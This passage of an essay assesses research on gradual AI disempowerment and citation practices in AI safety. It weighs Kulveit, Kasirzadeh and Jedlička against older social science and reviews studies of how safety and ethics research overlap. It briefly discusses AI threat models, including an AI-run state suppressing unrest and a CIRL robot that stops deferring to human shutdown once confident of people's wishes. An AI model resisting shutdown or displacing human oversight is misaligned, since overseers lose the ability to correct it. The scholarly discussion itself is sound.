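A commenter on Davidson's post answered that question. Charles I tried to rule without Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to these two. The kings did not lose power gently. Tilly's account supports the commenter, since the people who took control of the revenue from English kings were those who had to provide it, and they could refuse. For AI systems to displace rulers in the same way, they would have to be able to withhold something the rulers wanted. An AI that refused to work until it got its way would be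 openly disobedient, and gradual disempowerment was supposed to be an alternative to the older worry about disobedient machines.

Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger case on culture. Davidson argued that people with money would still decide what culture was worth producing. Kulveit answered that economists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas culture forms them. Anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing opinion in America, and Kulveit thought they had affected even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people writing the posts. Davidson found this interesting but noted that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. His opponents replied that people already own the companies that produce clickbait.

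### What the older theories did not say

Ricardo and Leontief had already imagined the complete replacement of human labour, but Ricardo's letter deals only with who could afford to consume. Tilly and scholars of rentier states explained what happens when a ruler stops needing taxpayers. Even an oil state, though, still needs soldiers, clerks and judges, and an oil company can't write laws or provide companionship. Kulveit and colleagues added the possibility that a single technology might take over all these roles at about the same time. British workers without the vote could still strike, but people who lost one source of influence in this scenario could not fall back on another.

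The claim that economy, culture and state affect each other is old, and most of the founders of sociology held some version of it. Kulveit and colleagues think, more specifically, that all three have served people well because they needed human participation, and that as this need disappears, each will make the others worse. In their account, new wealth from AI buys political influence, politicians relax the rules, and people learn from a culture made largely by AI to see handing over power as progress.

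Davidson pointed out that if the three systems reinforce each other and now serve people fairly well, they might equally keep each other doing so. One of the co-authors agreed that the systems are tightly connected but thought they could easily go wrong together. He worried most about a culture in which people came to admire those who handed power to AI fastest, and he believed the race between AI companies already showed the beginnings of one. Neither side had a model that would show whether the feedback keeps the systems serving people or makes them go wrong, or how much human work has to disappear before it switches from one to the other.

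## Gradual disempowerment and the sociology of conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes two accounts of how AI might slowly ruin humanity. He argues that both cite plenty of social science but make little use of it. One is the long January version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The other, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, appeared a year earlier.

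### Kasirzadeh's slow collapse

Most writers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, have imagined a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine turning the planet's resources into paperclips. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposed an alternative "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compared this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does very little damage.

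Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, governments watch almost everyone, and fake recordings have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people so distrustful that governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different ending, in which the economy and the state may function very well but no longer serve people.

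Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replied that the modern world is far more closely connected, and pointed to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but since most economies recovered within a few years, it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

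The charge of rediscovery has some force here too. Barry Turner, Perrow's predecessor, had already argued that disasters build up over years. Kasirzadeh cites neither of them, although she cites a study of automated trading with "normal accidents" in its title. Turner wrote about single disasters, so her hypothesis about a whole civilization goes beyond his. But his work would have helped with her remedy, a network of monitoring bodies that would warn when harms were approaching a dangerous threshold. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966. Local people had complained about the heap for years, but the National Coal Board had not acted on their warnings.

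### Half of Tilly

Jedlička credits both accounts with bringing the economy, politics and culture into discussions of existential risk, but he complains that they use the disciplines that study these subjects only superficially. He thinks this leaves them with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mostly adapts to it. He argues that both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, and that both neglect how people interpret a new technology, organise for or against it, and come into conflict. As a result, he says, they show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

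"Superficially" is too strong a word for Kulveit and colleagues. Their account of culture depends on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's theory that ideas compete and spread somewhat as genes do, and their account of the state depends on Tilly's explanation of why rulers bargained with their subjects. But they used only Tilly's work on what rulers need, and left out his work on how subjects organise to withhold it. Jedlička cites an earlier book, *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), in which Tilly asked how people with a grievance come to strike, riot or rebel.

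The charge fits Kasirzadeh better. She uses systems analysis, for which she credits the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the engineer Jay Forrester and the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. People appear in her analysis mainly as components. Jedlička acknowledges in a footnote that Kasirzadeh has written elsewhere about how the stories people tell about AI affect its risks.

A milder version of his own charge could be made against him. His paper covers Max Weber, Florian Znaniecki, symbolic interactionism, hermeneutics and social constructionism in a single sentence, and he admits that he has not turned his ideas into a procedure for writing better scenarios.

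### Open doors and railway gauges

Jedlička takes his definition of technological determinism from a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe, who later helped bring structural risk into AI policy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same article for a different reason. Dafoe wanted to defend determinism against critics who mostly used the word as an insult. He accepted that people can ignore a technology for a time, and that a close look at any single invention will show plenty of choice. But he thought that military and economic competition left much less choice over longer periods and larger areas.

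Jedlička prefers the metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He takes it from the historian Alex Roland, though the medievalist Lynn White had used it in 1962. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe agreed that technology merely opens the door, but said that competition "forces us through". His argument is that once one group gains an advantage by using a technology, the others must copy it or lose ground. Jedlička does not answer this argument, although Dafoe makes it in the article that Jedlička cites for his definition.

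The same difficulty affects his example of path dependence, in which past decisions limit later ones. He takes the general idea from the political scientist Paul Pierson and the example, the width of railway tracks, from the economic historian Douglas Puffert. British companies had built lines to different widths, and Parliament settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. The Great Western Railway's seven-foot track was arguably the better design, and its engines did well in official trials, but the narrower gauge already had about seven times as many miles of line. The United States had more than twenty gauges before the Civil War, and Jedlička says the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single gauge.

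Chance and politics helped to decide which gauge won, but any railway that wanted to exchange wagons with its neighbours needed the same gauge as they had. Many railways in the American South kept a five-foot gauge for two decades after the Civil War, then changed it over two days in 1886 because they were losing trade. Kulveit and colleagues could similarly accept that accidents will decide which company's models run the tax office, and still claim that some company's models will run it. Path dependence also makes early choices hard to undo, which supports their fear that people could not win back lost influence.

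Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently to AI. He draws on *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), in which Peter Hall and David Soskice argued that rich economies respond differently to the same shock because their institutions differ. The European Union's welfare states and labour laws might cushion workers against job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI by order. He thinks gradual scenarios tend to assume that the technology spreads fairly uniformly.

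Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that hold back on AI would fall behind, so the most powerful economies would be those where people had lost the most influence. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario includes rival American and Chinese blocs with separate technologies. China offers only limited reassurance, because a party that controls what the public reads about AI may protect people's jobs without giving them any say.

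The strength of competitive pressure is partly an empirical question. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when they fear attack or coercion by other states, so the pressure varies with the level of rivalry. If they are right, a treaty that reduced tension between the great powers would give people more of the choice that Jedlička believes they have, though it would not remove competition between companies.

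### Feedback in both directions

Engineers call feedback positive if it strengthens a change and negative if it counteracts the change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating. Jedlička claims that the feedback in both accounts is "exclusively" positive.

This is not quite true of Kasirzadeh. One of her footnotes allows for local recoveries, and another mentions a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. But she gives no example of a recovery, and when citizens resist surveillance in her account, governments respond with more of it. Jedlička blames the systems approach, citing C. Wright Mills's 1959 criticism of it. But Mills was criticizing Talcott Parsons, an American sociologist whose social systems seemed implausibly stable, and Kasirzadeh's systems don't have that problem. She could have corrected the omission from her own sources, since Meadows's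 introduction to systems thinking treats balancing feedback as one of the two basic kinds.

The claim that Kulveit and colleagues forget about negative feedback is wrong. They spend a whole section on the objection that the economy, culture and the state might keep each other in check, and they think such checks can backfire. For example, if AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them with taxes on AI, those people escape poverty but depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. One can dispute their argument that negative feedback will fail.

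Neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong the checks would have to be. Suppose that for every 100 workers AI replaces, employers spend some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules, which lets them replace another 110. Without resistance, each round is larger than the last. If protests and new laws save 30 of those 110 jobs, each round is only four-fifths the size of the one before, and the process dies out after about 500 workers have been replaced. Resistance can therefore stop the process even when it is much weaker than the pressure it opposes. If it saved only 5 of every 110 jobs, the rounds would keep growing, but more slowly. Jedlička is right that a scenario needs both kinds of feedback, but identifying them is not enough to predict the outcome.

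### Machine-breakers and soldiers

Jedlička's main examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers of the Swing Riots, who attacked threshing machines from 1830. He describes the Luddites as protesting against power looms, but the first Luddites, in Nottinghamshire, broke knitting frames of a kind their grandfathers had used, because employers were undercutting the trade by using them to make cheap, poor stockings. This supports his argument that people usually react to what a technology does to their position rather than to the technology itself.

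Jedlička adds that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. That is true of the Luddites. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. But he cites Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's history of the Swing Riots without using its conclusion that the farm labourers had more success. They found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that this was by far the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century.

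Sociologists of social movements would not expect anger alone to produce such a result. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, whom Jedlička also cites, argued in 1977 that movements depend on money and organisation as well as grievances. This is a problem for his argument, because people without wages have less to contribute to a union. He replies in effect that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than displaced workers were in the past. He imagines them facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth.

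Kulveit and colleagues do discuss conflict, though briefly. They write that unions lose leverage when employers can replace workers with AI, that the threat of an uprising restrains even dictators, and that AI might let a state predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Jedlička mentions the last point and fairly calls their treatment of conflict peripheral. He is less fair when he writes that they liken people to "cattle in an industrial farm" because AI will have neutralised or placated them. The phrase comes from a passage about people who can no longer understand or influence the economy.

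The sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots, which Jedlička cites to explain why upheavals are hard to foresee, also shows how a state might prevent them. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever happens, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, and the rest follow in turn until all 100 are rioting. If the police remove only the person who needed to see one rioter, the first person riots alone. But in real crowds many people are ready to join early, and the police don't know who they are. Timur Kuran, an economist Jedlička also cites, argued in 1989 that revolutions surprise everybody because people hide what they think of the government. Software that could infer those opinions from private messages would make them harder to hide.

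Past revolts are good evidence that people will resist, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat a state that no longer needed them. Successful rebels have often relied on people disobeying orders, as officers did in Moscow in 1991, and a fully automated state would not face that risk. Even the government that crushed the Luddites needed thousands of men willing to obey it. Jedlička partly concedes this. He warns against survivorship bias, because societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not be so lucky with machines cleverer than they are, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

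More depends on the years before automation is complete, when the state still needs people. Kulveit and colleagues say too little about why people would not use their remaining power then. One of their diagrams, adapted from simulations by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, gives part of an answer. In it, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do everything. If this is right, workers will be fairly content while they can still strike effectively, and will have lost much of that power by the time falling wages make them angry.

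### Acting in advance

Jedlička's best argument is that people do not wait to be harmed before they act. He starts from Merton's 1948 account of the self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their savings and it fails. People may likewise act on what they expect AI to do. Many writers expect a "technological singularity", when AI starts to improve itself very rapidly and transforms society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people cause because they expect this to happen. The social change could come before the technological singularity and might prevent it.

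Merton described prophecies that prevent their own fulfilment in 1936, using Marx as his example. Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and the masses more miserable. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised, and their unions slowed the trend. Jedlička also uses Marx to show how a theory can change the society it describes, but cites only Merton's later article. His "social singularity" is still more than a new name for Merton's idea, because it can also speed AI up, for example if governments that think AI's arrival is inevitable race to build it first. He does not explain how to tell when people's responses are strong enough to count as a social singularity.

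Some evidence suggests that people do organise in advance. Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months in 2023, before AI had taken many of their jobs, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Jedlička also lists hunger strikes in San Francisco and London later that year, and a website that AI industry insiders launched in January 2026 to poison the data that models learn from. In a YouGov poll that February, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

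These cases are stronger evidence that people will resist AI than that their resistance will redirect it. The writers' contract governs how studios use AI, not how quickly AI companies improve it, and Jedlička himself wrote that the protests were not yet large enough to halt AI's spread. The strike worked because the studios still needed writers. The contract ran only until May 2026, so the writers could keep its protections only by bargaining again, with studios that had much better models as an alternative to writers.

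## What citation and publication data show

Jedlička based his criticism on two texts, and the other complaints examined so far also concern particular papers and posts. Such cases can show that safety researchers sometimes overlook older work, but not how often they do it or whether other researchers do it less. Those questions require counting, which several groups have recently done. Most measured how far AI safety is from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms from systems already in use. AI ethics draws on critical theory and the social study of technology, so distance from it is an indirect clue to how safety researchers treat social science.

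### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. A paper with keywords from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. They classified authors in the same way and built a network of co-authors.

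They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. The figure is 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts against each field's figure but only once in the overall one. For example, 88 ties within safety, 68 within ethics and 32 between them would give 73, 68 and 83 per cent. If these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 per cent of ties would still have stayed within one. The gap between the fields is real, but 51 per cent is the right baseline for judging its size.

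The example leaves out people who work on both subjects, who made up 51 per cent (2,328) of the 4,564 authors in the network. The published percentages are almost exactly consistent with each other if Roytburg and Miller excluded these people from the calculation or assigned each of them to the nearer field. Either choice would make the two fields look more separate than they are.

The abstract also states that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the results give this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the paths. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a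 few people having very many co-authors. The share of researcher pairs that a chain of five collaborations can connect is better evidence of a gap between the fields. Such a chain connects 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

Roytburg and Miller say that co-authorship measures social separation and may miss intellectual influence. This is a serious limit in a dispute about attribution. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, took much of their account of the state from Tilly, who died in 2008, and co-authorship data can't show that influence. The keywords are also a problem because they include "Goodhart's law", which is named after a British economist, as a safety term. A paper that uses the term therefore counts as closer to safety.

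### Papers that do not mention each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other's field. It covered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged.

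By this measure, 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined the fields' concerns without discussing the other side's positions, 59 combined the concerns and discussed those positions, and 32 mainly attacked the other side.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to address the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether anyone refused. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, such as making a system cope with tampered inputs. These researchers may have nothing against AI ethics but no reason to bring it up.

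A more useful measure is the share of papers that never mention the other field, which is 60 per cent for safety papers and 75 per cent for ethics papers. If this is a sign of insularity, ethics researchers show more of it than safety researchers, which weakens critics' claim that insularity is peculiar to the safety community.

The scores are somewhat unreliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were.

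Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come close to making the charge when they warn that, if two fields coexist without engaging, researchers in one may find that concepts from the other have been "rediscovered" without citation. They present this as a possibility and count no examples. They also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", the strand of safety work that tries to bring in social science, and leave open which disciplines each field draws on.

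About one in seven of the 163 papers treats competition between AI developers as a collective action problem. These papers largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions but disagree about whether anyone could enforce cooperation. Olson and Ostrom had already studied collective action problems. The analysis records what each paper discusses but not whether it cites either of them.

### Research on people

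*Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, is mainly about racism against Black people. It examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of which Roytburg and Miller also used. Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract, identified 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics, and recorded the kind or kinds of evidence each paper used. None of the safety papers named Black communities in the abstract.

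| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 24 safety papers studied people. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the models would have missed any study that the abstract didn't mention. But studying people is different from using social science. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how a bonus affects unmeasured tasks without recruiting participants, and a safety researcher could apply their result without recruiting any either. Someone can also survey 500 chatbot users without having read any sociology.

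The figures also depend on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition, centred on the misalignment, misuse and loss of control of very capable systems. They found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, whereas Roytburg and Miller, with a broader definition, found about equal numbers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simpler definition, on which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most of AI ethics would then be part of AI safety, and a study of the distance between them would have little to measure. But they note that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers talk about the field.

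Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?* are about governance and policy, the category where one would expect most arguments about incentives and institutions. This is the paper's most telling number for structural risk, though the paper barely discusses it. More than a third of the 2,182 are about interpretability, so a count of citations to sociologists such as Giddens across the whole set would mostly reflect the habits of interpretability researchers, whom no critic expects to cite them.

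Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked researchers why so few of them work with human subjects. They surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference for both fields. In every discipline they compared, respondents valued human-subjects research more than they practised it. The biggest obstacles were time and money. One interviewee lost a grant and had to drop a study that would have cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

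Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. "Sociotechnical" researchers, who study AI together with its social setting, valued research with people more than technical researchers did. For a serious risk that is already present, the sociotechnical group rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than methods without them. In the statistical model, this preference is 0.32 points smaller for technical researchers and another 0.33 points smaller for a distant risk. That leaves a preference of only 0.09 points, or practically none, for a technical researcher considering human extinction.

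People who attend such a conference and then answer a survey about human research are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the real gap may be wider. The obstacles also explain only part of the critics' complaint. A lack of money can stop a researcher from running an experiment, but reading Ostrom requires neither a grant nor ethics approval. One interview suggests why a researcher who knows the older work might not cite it. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about an adviser interested only in improving test scores, and described a plan to slip in the social questions while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research.

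### A broader field, and its forums

For an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of academic literature up to November 2023, added papers that cited influential works or were cited by them, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. Others dealt with monitoring, deliberate attacks and machines that learn by trying dangerous things. Few discussed human extinction, which is evidence against the criticism that safety researchers care only about the end of the world. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

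Some of this breadth comes from the search terms. The database search covered papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and many people who write papers about robust classifiers wouldn't describe their work as AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no safety motive, which removed some of these papers but not all.

The review points out that AI researchers' concern with reliability mirrors that of engineers in aviation and nuclear power, but it does not count how many of the 383 papers cite those engineers. AI researchers would likely share this concern whether they had learned it from safety engineering or worked it out for themselves, so the resemblance doesn't show whether they rediscovered it.

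None of these samples includes forum posts, a limitation that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge in both of their papers. The omission is large for structural risk, because a sample of conference papers leaves out Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and the posts by Christiano and Krueger.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined four places where members of the field meet and produce knowledge: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these hold together an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, works through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads the papers that other forum members post. The student notices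 only then how much one community has shaped these decisions.

This is a plausible account of how rediscovery could happen, because at each step the student reads what the community recommends. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they cannot show that this one is unusually closed. A young economist also reads what economists recommend, attends their seminars and competes for their prizes. A user posted the study's abstract on LessWrong and received three comments. Two were about how hard it was to read, and in the third the user explained that someone else had written the paper.

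The forum has a substitute for referees. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how its members discuss AI risk, moderators check the quality of every newcomer's first contribution, and users then vote on posts and comments. The study also reports that 56.5 per cent of members work in computing. Such readers are more likely to notice when a post repeats a known result in computer science than when it repeats one in political science. The referees of *Diabetes Care* similarly failed to recognise the trapezoidal rule, which came from outside their field.

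### What would count as unusual

If a count of every reference in AI safety papers found that 3 per cent went to sociology, economics and political science, readers would need the figure for comparable fields to judge whether that was low.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) measures borrowing in the opposite direction, from computer science into other fields. Almost 75 per cent of papers that use AI cite at least one work of computer science, compared with less than 30 per cent of papers that don't. More than a quarter of the papers using AI therefore cite no computer science, though some of the researchers presumably learned the method from a colleague's paper and cited that instead. Still, computer scientists could make much the same complaint about other disciplines that social scientists make about AI safety.

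Two other studies come closer to providing a baseline. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), Morgan Frank and colleagues traced the references in AI papers back to 1950. Early AI researchers had strong links to philosophy, geography and art, while recent ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. In *We are Who We Cite* (2023), Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues examined about 77,000 papers on natural language processing. Less than 8 per cent of the citations went to linguistics. An index of how widely the papers spread their citations across fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

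AI research in general has therefore become more inward-looking, and a safety researcher trained in computer science probably picked up the habit there. This weakens the case for blaming the safety community's own forums and funders, though the references are still missing. Neither study separates safety papers from the rest, so safety researchers could be better or worse than the average AI researcher at citing other fields.

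Even with a good baseline, a count of references would be a poor measure of attribution. It would include the misplaced citations in the paper on token taxes, and it would not show that the disempowerment paper omits Acemoglu's work on democracy. It would also penalise anyone who used an idea so familiar that it no longer needs a citation.

### A direct test

To test the charge, researchers would therefore have to start from claims of novelty, not missing citations. They would first collect, say, 200 passages in which safety researchers present an idea about incentives, institutions or power as new. The sample should be drawn at random from forum posts, laboratory reports, policy articles and conference papers, so that critics don't fill it with embarrassing examples.

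The second step would be to collect 200 similar claims from another young field. Cryptocurrency research would suit because many of its authors trained in computing, and they too write about incentives and institutions on forums and in papers that no journal has reviewed. Adding AI ethics as a third group would show whether closer contact with social science reduces rediscovery.

Somebody would then rewrite every claim in plain language so that the people checking it could not tell where it came from. Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", for example, might become "a harmful process can continue no matter which people or machines carry out its steps". This step needs the most care because a loose paraphrase makes almost any idea look old, so the original author should approve the wording before anyone starts searching.

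Two specialists from different disciplines would each spend a fixed time, perhaps four hours, looking for an earlier statement of each claim. They would have to produce the passage itself, because it is too easy to assume that a writer such as Weber covered the point somewhere. Other judges would compare the two passages without seeing names or dates and decide whether they make the same claim and lead to the same predictions. Language models could do much of the searching cheaply, but a model may recognise a paraphrased claim from its training data, so people should check a share of the results.

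The specialists will miss some earlier statements, and the investigators can estimate how many by planting claims they know to be old. If the specialists find a source for 32 of 40 planted claims, they are catching about 80 per cent. If they also find an uncredited source for 48 of the 200 safety claims, or 24 per cent, the true share is probably nearer 30 per cent.

The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the specialists find uncredited sources for 30 per cent of the claims in one field and 20 per cent in the other. With 50 claims from each field, the margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about 17 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 from each, it would be about 8 points, just enough to conclude that one field does worse.

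Once the matching was finished, the investigators would reveal the names and ask each researcher who had made an unattributed claim where the idea came from. Some would have cited the source in another paper, and others would have learned the idea second-hand from a colleague. The investigators could also run an ordinary search using the researcher's own vocabulary to see whether the older work was reasonably easy to find.

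For each remaining match, a specialist would read further in the older text and list what the later author could have used, such as a measurement, an objection or a remedy that had already failed. If the list were empty, the missing citation would be only a discourtesy to the earlier author. The list for Christiano's first story would be longer, starting with Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies.

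## Whether rediscovery is a fault: critics and safety researchers

Nobody seems to have run such a test, so critics and safety researchers mostly argue from examples and personal experience. They also disagree about what a bad result would mean. Some safety researchers readily admit that they rediscover old ideas and see nothing wrong with it.

### A framework and its readers

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on incomplete contracts, argued in a series of Twitter posts that LessWrong's norms kept out people with different training. His first example was an economist who had written a theoretical paper on alignment, of the form "if x, then y", and posted about it on the forum. By his account, commenters kept objecting that x was false and never considered whether y followed. The economist asked him what the point of taking part was and, as far as he knew,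 never worked on alignment again. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked for a link, but Hadfield-Menell would not identify the economist, so nobody else could check the story.

He then turned to his own work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which he, Stuart Russell and two colleagues had published in 2016. CIRL is a mathematical description of a person and a robot working together. They share the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from the person's behaviour. In a related paper, they worked out when such a robot would let the person switch it off.

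Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for permission, the person will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. A robot already certain that the action was good would gain nothing by waiting. Safety researchers on LessWrong therefore objected that a very capable robot might learn so much about people's wishes that it would no longer have reason to defer to them.

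Hadfield-Menell agreed with the objection. He had offered CIRL as a language for stating alignment problems precisely, not as a solution to them. Yet for about ten years, he wrote, people from LessWrong had come to his laboratory and conferences to persuade him that it was not a solution. He wanted them to judge the paper by its claims.

Habryka replied that Russell, the best-known author, had promoted CIRL much more boldly in talks and a popular book, and that readers had reasonably responded to Russell. He counted more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL on LessWrong, and said he had read the paper more than five times. Hadfield-Menell had never posted a correction there.

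Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student in the same research group, thought each of them was partly right. He found Hadfield-Menell's interpretation the natural one and guessed that the typical LessWrong commenter had not read the CIRL paper. But he said academic referees had misread it in the same way, and had criticised later papers in this line of work for containing no new algorithm.

Only one part of the argument directly concerned credit. Hadfield-Menell said that a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey introduced the possibility that a robot has the wrong model of human preferences as if Hadfield-Menell's own 2017 paper had left it out. The 2017 paper had analysed that possibility. If his description of Carey's paper is fair, readers would credit it with raising a question that others had already studied.

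The rest of the exchange is weak evidence of rediscovery, because it concerns readers who knew about a paper and misunderstood it. It still matters because outsiders are most likely to recognise an old idea. If economists leave after one bad experience, they won't be there to point out when somebody reinvents a result about bonuses. Another participant, Esben Kran, said that some researchers on extinction risk had brought LessWrong's notation into 60-year-old fields without understanding what was already there.

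Habryka thought academia was far less welcoming. He wrote that an outsider who submits a paper to a journal typically waits six months or more and then receives a confused rejection. Kran answered that machine learning conferences give feedback within about a month. Arun Jose, another participant, complained that academics who had recently taken up alignment often failed to do even a basic search of the existing work, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that many newcomers had not done the background reading.

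Habryka eventually wrote a long summary conceding that Hadfield-Menell's own view of CIRL had received little attention, which he called sad. Hadfield-Menell declined to read the summary because it began by disputing his account of academic norms. He had already said that such experiences affected how much he cited LessWrong and whether he recommended it to students, so forum writers may lose credit too.

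### A list of reinventions

In the LessWrong thread *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented*, a user asked for examples and for ways to improve. One answer was "superposition", interpretability researchers' term for a neural network representing more features than it has neurons. Another was comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Economists have taught it since Ricardo. The user who suggested it complained that Yudkowsky had reinvented only part of the idea, in a post that showed disdain for economics textbooks.

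Someone else offered to bet that Yudkowsky already knew about comparative advantage when he wrote the post. If so, he did not rediscover the idea, but the charge that he carelessly left out the attribution is stronger. Hardly any of the other examples came from social science, so the thread adds little to the case about structural risk.

Several participants disagreed that rediscovery is a fault. One argued that researchers have limited time to split between looking for earlier work and thinking about the problem, and that it would be "nuts" to make them finish all the searching first. This person often skipped the search, expected to be reinventing something, and was grateful if a commenter then supplied the earlier source. When that happens, the person wrote, "nothing went wrong anywhere in this process!" Another participant said that scientists reinvent ideas all the time and often explain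 them better the second time. A third wanted more scholarship and humility, but thought that only people doing active research or outreach needed to worry. That would exempt students but still include the writers whom critics of AI safety research have in mind.

### What rediscovery costs

The earlier author loses credit, and universities and funders look at citations when they decide whom to support. If safety researchers use a sociologist's work without citing it, the sociologist has less reason to do more work that would help them. Safety researchers can lose credit the same way. In the discussion of *Publish or perish*, one commenter warned that people who only post their ideas on LessWrong will get fewer citations and may see others take the ideas.

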